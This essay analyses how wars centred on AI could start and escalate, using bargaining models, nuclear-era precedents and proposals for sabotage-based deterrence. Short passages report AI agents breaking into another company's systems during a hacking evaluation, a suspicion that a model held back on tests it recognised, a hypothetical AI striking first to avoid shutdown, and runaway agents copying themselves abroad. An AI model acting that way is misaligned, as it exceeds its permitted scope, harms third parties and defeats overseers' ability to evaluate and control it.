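# How wars centred on AI could unfold, end and be recovered from

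## What is a war centred on AI?

A war centred on AI is an armed conflict in which artificial intelligence is what the sides fight over, what they attack, what shapes their decisions, or the enemy itself. The United States and China, which lead AI development, have never fought such a war, but events resembling parts of one have occurred. Iran struck data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and in July AI agents that the American developer OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. These events have little in common beyond the technology, and a promise that settled one would not resolve the other, so it helps to sort the possible conflicts by the part AI plays.

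### Four kinds of conflict

A state may go to war to stop a rival's AI programme. The attacker expects the rival's future systems to leave it defenceless and strikes while it still can. In principle, it has no reason to keep fighting once the programme has stopped. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, count such a war among the dangers of an AI race between the United States and China, though they doubt that either would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research.

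AI infrastructure can also become a main target in a war about something else. Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, are then targeted alongside refineries and airfields. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) compare this with the Cold War, when planners kept lists of enemy airfields and missile silos, and they cite Iran's strikes on two Amazon data centres as a sign that data centres have already become targets. Ending such a war means settling the original dispute.

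In other wars AI makes or shapes the decisions. Its role can be limited to ranking targets for an officer to choose from, or extend to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Rendall and colleagues worry that automation will cut the time leaders have to think in a crisis, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating even a nuclear launch. Many large future wars will probably involve some of this, so calling a war "AI-driven" means little without saying which decisions the software made.

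Finally, people could end up fighting an AI system that no government directs. There would be no capital to occupy and perhaps nobody to bargain with. Rendall and colleagues describe how such a conflict might start even if both sides would rather cooperate. If humans fear that the system will gain the upper hand, and the system expects that humans may shut it down, each has a reason to move first. This scenario is theoretical, and the nearest real event, the July incident, fell far short of a bid for power. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents compromised a third party's systems while running a hacking evaluation.

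A hypothetical crisis shows how one kind of conflict can turn into another. Arden's spies report that its rival, Velm, is weeks from finishing a model that could do most AI research by itself. Arden has no comparable model, so its hackers wreck the cooling at the data centre where Velm is training the model. So far this is an attack on an AI programme, but the data centre also hosts software that Velm's air defence depends on. Velm's generals, whose air defence is now impaired, mistake the sabotage for the start of an invasion and send drones against Arden's data centres and the power lines that feed them. Arden's commanders have only minutes to answer each raid, so they let an AI system choose which launch sites to hit, and they approve its lists in bulk. One list includes a base that holds nuclear missiles. Velm has also released AI agents into Arden's networks. By the time the two governments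 agree on a ceasefire, the agents have lost contact with their operators and copied themselves onto servers in four other countries, where they continue their attacks.

The dual-use data centre is the least far-fetched link in that chain, since the same chips can serve an army and a bank. The runaway agents have the least evidence behind them.

### What an AI capability consists of

A trained AI model is a very large set of learned numbers, called model weights. To train a model, developers process enormous amounts of text and other data on thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for this kind of calculation, and software gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Inference means running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both training and inference need processing power, known as compute.

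Clancy and Naugle compare training a model to designing and prototyping an aircraft, and running the model to flying the aircraft every day. A rack of servers in a training centre tends to draw 100 kilowatts or more, compared with 15 to 30 for a rack that only runs models, although agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) are narrowing the gap. If an attacker destroyed a training centre, the next model would be delayed but the current one would keep running elsewhere. An attacker could cut off today's service by destroying the centres that run models, but the weights would survive in any backup.

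The parts of an AI capability differ in what an enemy can do to them and what their owner can do to save them.

| Part | Destroy | Steal | Copy | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Yes, by smuggling or capture | Only with advanced chip factories | Yes, as freight |
| Data centres | Yes; they are large and fixed | Only by taking the ground they stand on | No; the owner must build another | No, though the machines inside can go |
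| Electricity and cooling water | Yes, at plants, lines and pumps | Only by seizing the source | No | Only as far as grids and pipes reach |
| Model weights | Only by erasing every copy | Yes, by hacking or through an insider | Yes, like any file | Yes, over a network or on a drive |
| Training data | Only by erasing every copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skilled people | Attackers can kill or scatter them | A rival can recruit or coerce them | No; new experts take years to train | Yes |

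The physical parts depend on one another. Clancy and Naugle's basic unit is a cabinet of four servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, which together perform about 128 quadrillion calculations a second. Above roughly 100 kilowatts per rack, air cannot remove enough heat and the machines need liquid cooling. An attacker can therefore idle the chips without damaging them by stopping the pumps or the substation. In Clancy and Naugle's model, a shortage of any one input limits the use of all the others. The inputs take different lengths of time to replace, which suggests that the sensible target is whichever takes longest to restore. The model is a diagram of causes and effects that nobody has yet tested against data, but this part of it is close to common sense.

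Hackers may also be able to reach the power supply. Dragos, a firm that protects industrial systems, tested a frontier model on a mock power plant, giving it almost no information. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes the firm's chief AI officer as saying that the model found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that trip a grid's circuit breakers. The test took place in a laboratory, and Dragos was working with OpenAI at the time.

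Unlike a building, a model's weights can be copied, so a thief gains the model while the victim keeps it. Bombing the machine that holds the weights may achieve nothing if there is a copy in another country. A rival can also do without the weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the better model's answers. Some developers publish their weights, which makes theft unnecessary. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts these open-weight models four to six months behind the best and expects them to reach the cyber skills of OpenAI's current leading models during 2027. The NCSC relies on measurements by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had found a lag of six to ten months in 2025.

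Hardware still matters, because weights do nothing without chips and electricity. A country with stolen weights but few chips can run fewer copies and serve fewer users. People are harder to classify. They can flee with what they know, and a government can train replacements, but Clancy and Naugle note that this is expensive and the replacements arrive late.

### Leads, and reasons to strike first

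A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Rendall and colleagues define it, would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which they treat as still only a theoretical possibility, would be far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Strategists worry that it could emerge through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, that research produces better AI systems, and the cycle speeds up.

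A state that alone developed very advanced AI might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Whether any lead in AI would be decisive is open to dispute, but fear of such a lead can do damage either way. AI capability, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count from outside, so two governments could look at the same programme and disagree about who is ahead.

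That fear is the usual motive in the literature for preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States might calm it by persuading adversaries that America would not trample them even if it could. The writers it draws on differ widely over how likely such a war is. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Bombing a training centre because its models may confer dominance in two years would be preventive, while disabling servers that seem about to launch a cyberattack would be pre-emptive. AI could blur this distinction. If leaders believe that a rival's intelligence explosion has begun and could bring dominance within weeks instead of years, a preventive strike may feel pre-emptive to them.

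### AI capability in late 2026

The best AI models can now break into a well-protected computer network without human help, at least in a test. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber operations. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, won administrative control of the research domain in all 12 of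 its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The hardest targets are still beyond these models. In Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also failed the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's first public model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning that it can contribute to the development of better AI.

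### How far to trust the evidence

Real events are the most reliable evidence, but there are very few of them. The 2026 strikes show that a state will hit data centres and that cheap drones can reach them. The strikes happened during a war that was not about AI, so they can't show how a government would act if it thought a rival was about to become unbeatable.

There are many tests of AI capability, and it is easy to read too much into them. In the Zero Energy test, according to Help Net Security, AISI switched off the models' safeguards, no security team watched the network, a Windows feature that guards credentials was off, and the software lacked recent patches. A mistake in the router's set-up also let the models reach protected internal services without first having to break through the defences around them. A military network with alert defenders would be harder to break into. But the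 test may also understate the danger, since better tools, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the results. The NCSC's assessment seems about right. It thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, but it does not take the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

Developers' reports on their own models need more caution because the developers also sell those models. Some of their claims have outside support. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, to find 81 previously unknown flaws, which Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated as high severity. A newer problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor, and thezvi suspects that it held back on the biology tests.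 That is a guess based on uneven scores, but if it is right, a low score is less reassuring than it used to be.

Only indirect evidence exists for how a war between great powers would unfold. A wargame, in which people play out a crisis under set rules, can reveal a move that nobody had considered, but it can't show how likely that move is, because the players risk nothing and the designers chose the options. Formal models show what follows from their premises, which may be wrong. Clancy and Naugle, for instance, assume that national AI power depends on total compute and leave out gains in efficiency, so a country that learned to do more with fewer chips would make their forecasts wrong. Research on how past wars ended draws on many real wars, but none was over AI, and in most of them each side could at least roughly count the other's forces.

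Forecasts of AI's cyber capabilities have been poor, mostly because they underestimated the pace of progress. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

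## Why would a state fight over a rival's AI?

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why states sometimes fight anyway. Suppose that Arden and Velm, the rivals in the invented crisis above, dispute a prize worth 1, which might be territory, influence or a share of what AI produces. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.2 to the damage whoever won. Fighting is therefore worth 0.3 on average to each of them, and any split that gives Arden between 0.3 and 0.7 is better for both. A more destructive war widens that range. Fearon argued that governments sometimes fail to agree on such a split mainly because they misjudge each other or can't trust each other to keep the deal.

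### Misjudging a rival's strength

Governments know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have a reason to lie, since a weak state gains by appearing strong. If Arden and Velm each put their own chance of victory at 75%, each will demand at least 0.55 of what is in dispute. Those demands add up to 1.1, so no split can satisfy both.

AI makes this kind of mutual optimism easier because it is hard to measure from outside. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. A government also has trouble proving its strength, because if it shows its rival the software flaw it plans to exploit, the rival can repair the flaw.

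*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains differing views on whether faster AI development would help. Sarah Kreps thinks it could. She sees the run-up to AGI as the dangerous time, because everyone expects a transformative technology and nobody can tell how close a rival is to it. She compares this with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba while deeply unsure of each other. In her view, moving quickly would shorten this uncertain period, provided governments could follow one another's progress through published test results, the scale of training runs and data centres' electricity use. Once AGI arrived, it might also help leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. She imagines governments and companies running their own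 simulations under shared rules for testing them.

The argument depends heavily on transparency. Kreps assumes a moderate amount of it, and she concedes that a state that discloses its progress while its rival hides may end up worse off. Racing could easily increase secrecy, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to. Miles Brundage, who wrote the opposing chapter, thinks the haste itself is dangerous. He notes that developers' safety reports describe days or weeks of outside testing, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for months.

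The two also expect different timelines. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so speeding it up would shorten a long, nervous wait. Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to right, there is little waiting left to shorten, and governments have little time to agree on what they will disclose. Neither view has much support beyond reasoning and the nuclear analogy.

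### Promises that a stronger rival won't keep

Even if two governments knew everything about each other, they could still go to war. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how this can happen. When power is shifting, the declining state knows that the rising state can't credibly promise to be generous later.

A small model makes the condition exact. Let the prize be worth 1 in each period, say a year. Arden wins a war with probability p if it fights now, but only p − s if it waits, because Velm's AI is improving. A war reduces Arden's payoff by c in every period from then on. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much next year's gains count compared with this year's.

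If Arden fights now, it can expect p − c in every period, which adds up to (p − c)/(1 − d). If it waits, the most that Velm can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year Velm needs to give Arden only what Arden could get by fighting then, which is p − s − c per period, or nothing if that figure is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d·max(0, p − s − c)/(1 − d). Multiply both totals by (1 − d), and Arden fights if

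p − c > (1 − d) + d·max(0, p − s − c).

With p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and d = 0.9, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 − s). Arden fights when s exceeds about 0.08, so a fall in its chance of victory from 50% to a little under 42% is enough. Both states would prefer a deal that gave Arden 40% of the prize every year, and Velm would willingly sign one. But next year Velm will be stronger and will have no reason to keep giving Arden that share, so Arden attacks before then, even though neither state has miscalculated.

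The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If Velm gains 40 percentage points in one year, Arden would need to receive three times the whole prize at once to make waiting worthwhile. If Velm gains the same 40 points at four a year, it can keep the peace by handing over about two-thirds of the prize in the first year and less in each year after that. This is why strategists worry so much about an intelligence explosion, which could compress into months a change that governments might otherwise have managed through negotiation. Speed is also a problem for Kreps's argument, because faster development might reduce the uncertainty between rivals while making it harder for them to trust any bargain. Openness would help with trust only if it showed that the shift was smaller or slower than the weaker side feared.

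### When war costs more than the prize

Those numbers suit a limited war. If c exceeds p, the left side of the condition is negative while the right side can't be, so Arden would rather lose the entire prize than fight, however fast Velm rises. The harm from a full war between nuclear powers would surely outweigh almost anything they could be fighting over, so by this reasoning the United States and China should never fight one to stop an AI programme.

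The zero in the formula stands for a future in which Velm takes everything in dispute but otherwise leaves Arden alone. The exception is when Arden's leaders expect something much worse from a superintelligent Velm, such as the overthrow of their state. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the term "trampling" for using dominance in AI to threaten another country's survival. If a loss of h in every later period replaces the zero, Arden fights when p − c > (1 − d) − d·h.

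If c is 2 and p and d are unchanged, war now is worth −1.5 per period. Arden then fights if h is greater than about 1.8, which means that it must think domination worse than nuclear war. If trampling is only a possibility, h is multiplied by its probability, so an 18% chance of trampling is enough to start a war when h is 10, but an 89% chance is needed when h is 2. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a preventive war between nuclear powers makes sense only to leaders who believe that the alternative is even worse and fairly likely. Some people did rank outcomes that way during the Cold War, and used the slogan "better dead than Red".

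Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think leaders won't reach that point. Politicians with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack could end a rival's programme. In the model, disbelief lowers the chance that leaders assign to trampling, and doubts about the attack lower p. Nuclear weapons raise c. Some analysts think espionage might also help by making any lead short-lived.

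The same paper also gives reasons for worry. States that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars before. The United States was willing to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and its leaders might take that risk again if a rival's AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Rivals may also fear that AI will find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop their missiles in flight. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might decide to act while the deterrent still works. An AI race would also raise the risk of a war over Taiwan.

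The Cuban missile crisis is weaker evidence than it first appears that a state would fight over a rival's weapons. President Kennedy ran a terrible risk, but he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some of his advisers wanted, and he ended the crisis with a trade that included removing American missiles from Turkey. He and Khrushchev found the kind of bargain that Fearon argues should exist.

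Disbelief is probably the least durable of the protections. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as already saying in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although he may have meant commerce as much as conquest. Disbelief is also awkward to rely on, because leaders who dismiss superintelligence have little reason to attack a rival but also little reason to guard against losing control of their own systems. Evidence strong enough to make them take the technology seriously could push them towards safety measures or towards a first strike.

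In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that an AI race leads to war only if a government acquires a motive to use force and then decides that force is a good idea despite the likely consequences. He thinks leaders' expectations of AI matter more at both steps than how fast it is really advancing. Mueller doubts that China would necessarily want to attack. Its leaders might let American companies do the expensive pioneering, copy the results and trust themselves to put the technology to better use, in which case bombing those companies would be self-defeating. He also points out that a country that had reached AGI first might strike to keep its monopoly.

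Fearon argues in his chapter in the same volume that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, and that the prospect of a rival's lead doesn't justify pre-emptive attacks. Leaders who accept this have no reason to expect trampling, so the exception no longer applies.

### Preventive wars that leaders rejected

American leaders have twice seen a hostile power get close to nuclear weapons or build up an arsenal while the United States was much stronger, and both times they considered attacking. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it kept a large lead for several years afterwards. Some officials wanted to attack while that lead lasted. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly favoured starting a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The Air Force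 suspended the head of its war college, Orvil Anderson, for similar talk. NSC-68, the government's main strategy paper, had already rejected the idea in April 1950. It argued that atomic bombing alone wouldn't make Moscow surrender, that Soviet troops could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find an unprovoked attack repugnant.

President Eisenhower wondered privately in September 1953 whether the country had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment. By August 1954 he was telling reporters that he wouldn't listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war. The basic security policy he approved in January 1955 ruled it out, and the Soviet Union tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb that November.

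China was a much easier target. In July 1963 the Kennedy administration sounded out Khrushchev, without success, about joint action against China's nuclear programme, or at least Soviet tolerance of an American attack. State Department analysts then advised that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power very little and that an attack would delay it by a few years at best. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a weapon than attack its facilities without provocation. China tested one the following month.

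In the model's terms, the shift in China's case was too small to fight over. The Soviet shift was large, but Americans expected it to end in a tense balance and didn't think a Soviet bomb would leave them defenceless. American reluctance is still striking, since a preventive war in 1950 would have done far less damage to American cities than one against China would do now. Part of the explanation, which the model leaves out, is that officials thought starting such a war would be wrong.

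These cases are evidence against the idea that a state will attack whenever a dangerous rival is gaining on it. They don't show what a government would do if it expected a rival to become unbeatable, because none of these administrations expected that. Governments have also attacked nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with.

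### Could the leading state reassure its rivals?

Mueller lists three ways to discourage a preventive attack: protect the programme so that an attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes ways for the United States to reassure its rivals, and these differ greatly in strength.

| Measure | Why it might reassure a rival | Main weakness |
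|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Breaking a promise costs reputation at home and abroad | A dominant state may stop caring about its reputation |
| Rules on respecting sovereignty in the documents that define how AI models should behave | Models would refuse to help attack another country | Developers can't yet guarantee refusals |
| Limits on models' abilities, enforced by the chips | Models would lack the most threatening skills | The hardware may be years away, and ordinary research could still produce weapons |
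| Officials with a record of restraint, and tighter control by Congress over war and covert action | A president would find it harder to attack alone | Officials change, and the law has gaps |
| Escrow, which leaves valuable assets with a third party | The holder could seize or destroy them after an attack | The sum may look trivial beside the gains from dominance |
| "Active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks | The owner couldn't use them to strike first | Either side might deceive the sensors, and other weapons would remain |
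| Automatic degradation, which disables the owner's key assets if it strikes first | Breaking the promise would bring its own punishment | A false alarm could be disastrous |

The first four could begin soon. The others are speculative, and the paper says that Washington is very unlikely to accept them today.

To test such measures, the appendices model a government that is either restrained or aggressive. Its rival can't tell which, and has to decide whether to attack before that government becomes dominant. Spending money up front doesn't signal restraint, because an aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding the attack. It will therefore spend whatever a restrained one would and then wait for its chance to dominate. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise works better, but it must be at least as large as the gain from domination.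 That gain could be enormous, and AI might make the country so rich that a penalty large enough to deter it today would no longer deter it later. The paper calls this the power-shift problem.

Governments also change their minds or lose elections, and dominance itself may tempt people who used to be cautious. According to the paper, a rival will hold back only while the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm of a preventive war divided by the harm of being trampled. If trampling would be five times as bad as the war, the limit is 20%. But the appendix applies this formula to a case where the penalty already outweighs the gain from domination, so even a government that turned aggressive would be deterred. The limit matters when the penalty is too small to deter, which is the more likely case.

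The political measures look weak by this standard. Strengthening Congress is the most concrete of them, but a past proposal and the current rules both have gaps. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required presidents to consult Congress before any significant armed conflict, which it defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week. An attack that machines carried out in an afternoon would arguably have met neither condition. Presidents must normally tell the intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but exceptions allow them to leave most members of Congress uninformed indefinitely. Some reforms might even backfire. If the Pentagon suddenly announced special oversight for secret AI weapons, rivals could conclude that such weapons were coming.

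The most promising idea is an escrow of AI chips, in which the United States would keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If it attacked another country, the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed. American forces could try to seize the chips first, but they would then have to strike the host and the victim at once, which is harder than striking the victim alone. The main weakness is that model weights can be copied. A government that kept a copy of its best model and enough chips at home to run it would lose some computing capacity by breaking its promise not to attack, but might still have all it needed.

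Real rivals would be less certain of the danger than the one assumed so far. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would use it to trample them. If the first has a probability of one half, and each of the others has a probability of one half given that the ones before it hold, the chance of trampling is one in eight, which is already below the 20% limit in the example. Reassurance then only has to keep that chance low, and a rival that expects to catch up needs protection only until it does. The paper similarly concludes that restraint is very hard to prove to a rival that is convinced of the danger, but much more feasible to prove to one that is merely worried.

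Any promise of restraint would have to cover companies as well as the government. *Demonstrating Restraint* quotes a dissertation in which Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo as an extension of American state power. Washington's public language is a more immediate obstacle. As Rendall and colleagues note, the Trump administration has announced that it is pursuing "global AI dominance", and a rival that takes the phrase literally has little reason to believe such a promise.

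## How could sabotage grow into open war?

A government that doubts its rival's promises of restraint has options short of war, such as sabotaging the rival's training run, perhaps without the rival ever learning who did it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence based on the threat of such sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state would hold back from a bid for dominance in AI because it expected its rivals to wreck the project.

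### The case for threatening sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues assume that sole control of superintelligence would give a state a decisive strategic advantage. Its rivals would also be in danger if that state lost control of the system, so they have reason to interfere in either case. They also have the means to do so. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, and that most developers guard their secrets badly. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer in a race can't easily spare.

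They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion and turn a lead of a few months into a very large one.

Part of the argument is a prediction that states will sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. The rest is advice on making the sabotage less dangerous. States should let rivals know they are ready to sabotage, so that nobody has to guess. They should avoid fortifying data centres, and should build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should also discuss which projects they would find intolerable, and accept inspections so that a data centre running ordinary chatbots isn't mistaken for a threat.

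### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, ordered from mild to severe. Starting with a mild attack gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether that is enough. Suppose Arden again fears Velm's AI research and this time follows the ladder.

Arden begins by spying. Its hackers enter the network of Velm's leading developer to find out how far the project has got. If Velm discovers them, it can't tell whether they came to watch, to steal the weights or to prepare an attack, since all three need much the same access. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold stresses this overlap in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He notes that Washington and Moscow gave each other's spies some leeway during the Cold War, but that spying on an AI project can also help the spying country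 build its own system. Velm will probably tighten its security, which leaves Arden less informed and therefore more suspicious. Arden can stop here if what it has learned is reassuring and it doesn't suspect that Velm planted the information.

Covert sabotage comes next. An insider alters the training data, or hackers introduce small errors so that the finished model performs poorly. Training runs also fail by accident, so Velm may blame its own engineers for the sabotage and try again, or it may blame Arden for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works even if the victim can't identify the attacker, because a developer that expects sabotage from somebody already has less reason to start. But if Velm doesn't realise that the failure was a warning, Arden will have to do something more visible.

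Some conflicts might not go beyond sabotage. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. In these exercises, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both kept developing AI at a slower pace. MIRI cautions that the sample is small.

If Arden openly uses a cyberattack to shut down the cooling at Velm's training centre, or the power station that feeds it, and threatens to do worse, Velm knows it has been attacked but still has to work out what the attack means. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes how a limited attack on infrastructure can look like a failure to anyone who counts only the damage, when the attacker's aim was to show that it could get in and might return. Velm might therefore conclude that Arden tried to do more and couldn't,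 and press on. Or, if the power station also supplies an air base, Velm might mistake the attack for the start of an invasion, as in the earlier example. Remote sites with their own power would make the second mistake less likely, but Velm could still mistake restraint for weakness.

The next step is missiles or drones. The data centres that Iran struck in the Gulf were in countries without nuclear weapons, but Velm has nuclear missiles. If Arden fires missiles at Velm's homeland, Velm may have only minutes to decide whether they carry nuclear warheads. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A few conventional strikes would start an open war but leave much of Velm's AI programme running, so Arden would be tempted to strike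 again.

Delaney extends the list in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He places frequent assassinations of leading researchers just below missile strikes, and puts tactical nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere above missile strikes. The electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude explosion would destroy electronics across a continent, so the attack would not be meaningfully limited to AI.

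Some steps on this escalation ladder are much larger than others. Governments already hack one another, but a missile attack on a rival's data centre would break with decades of caution between nuclear powers. If cyberattacks failed, Arden would have to give up or take a far greater risk than before.

### Would anyone see the danger in time?

Arden's plan depends on knowing what Velm is doing, and Arnold doubts that Arden could find out. Spies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are much harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. Research spread across many sites would be harder to follow, and a sudden breakthrough might leave no time to respond.

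Even good intelligence would raise many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose there are 1,000 large AI projects and 5% of them, or 50, are dangerous. Arden's intelligence service flags 80% of the dangerous projects (40) and 10% of the harmless ones (95). Only 40 of the 135 flagged projects, or about 30%, are dangerous. The service also misses ten dangerous projects.

Arden could demand stronger evidence. If a stricter test flagged 60% of the dangerous projects and 2% of the harmless ones, 30 of the 49 flagged projects would be dangerous, or about 61%, but the test would miss 20 other dangerous projects. A second source as accurate as the original one would help more. Of the 135 projects the original source flagged, it would flag 32 dangerous ones and about 10 harmless ones again, so 77% of the projects flagged by both would be dangerous. This works only if the sources are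 independent, which two spies who have read the same misleading memo are not.

Poor odds wouldn't necessarily hold Arden back. Let C be the harm to Arden from carrying out an attack, and D the harm from leaving a dangerous project alone. If attacks always work, attacking a flagged project pays on average when

(40/135) × D > C,

which means that D must be about 3.4 times C. If attacks work half the time, D must be about 6.8 times C. Leaders who thought that a rival's superintelligence would end their state could easily accept those terms, although seven in ten of the projects they attacked would be harmless.

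Velm can reason the same way. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to success, and so attacks first. Mazarr, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller made a similar criticism in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to investigate. Their reply is a fair defence of MAIM as a prediction, but it is less convincing as a defence of MAIM as advice, because states that have prepared sabotage in advance can act on a false alarm more quickly.

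Inspections would reduce the false alarms, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. MIRI objects that this is circular, because Arden can't credibly threaten to punish activity that it can't see, and it needs the inspections to see it. Arden would have to threaten something else, such as harmless data centres or targets unrelated to AI, and Velm would have good reason to resist such blackmail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* is more hopeful, and suggests that governments could improve both their visibility into rival projects and their ability to sabotage them. Improving sabotage alone wouldn't reduce the false alarms.

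### Where is the line?

Deterrence usually involves a red line, an act that a state has said it will punish. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent, because a state can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. GPT-6.2 Astra, with its "High" rating for AI self-improvement, is arguably one such step. A more exact red line may not help. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) warned that the more precisely a threshold is defined, for example as a score on a particular test, the less well it matches the danger.

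Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems engineering its own successors would be a clear enough line, and that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody has defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their limits through talks, and if talks failed, an early act of mild sabotage would show a rival that it had gone too far.

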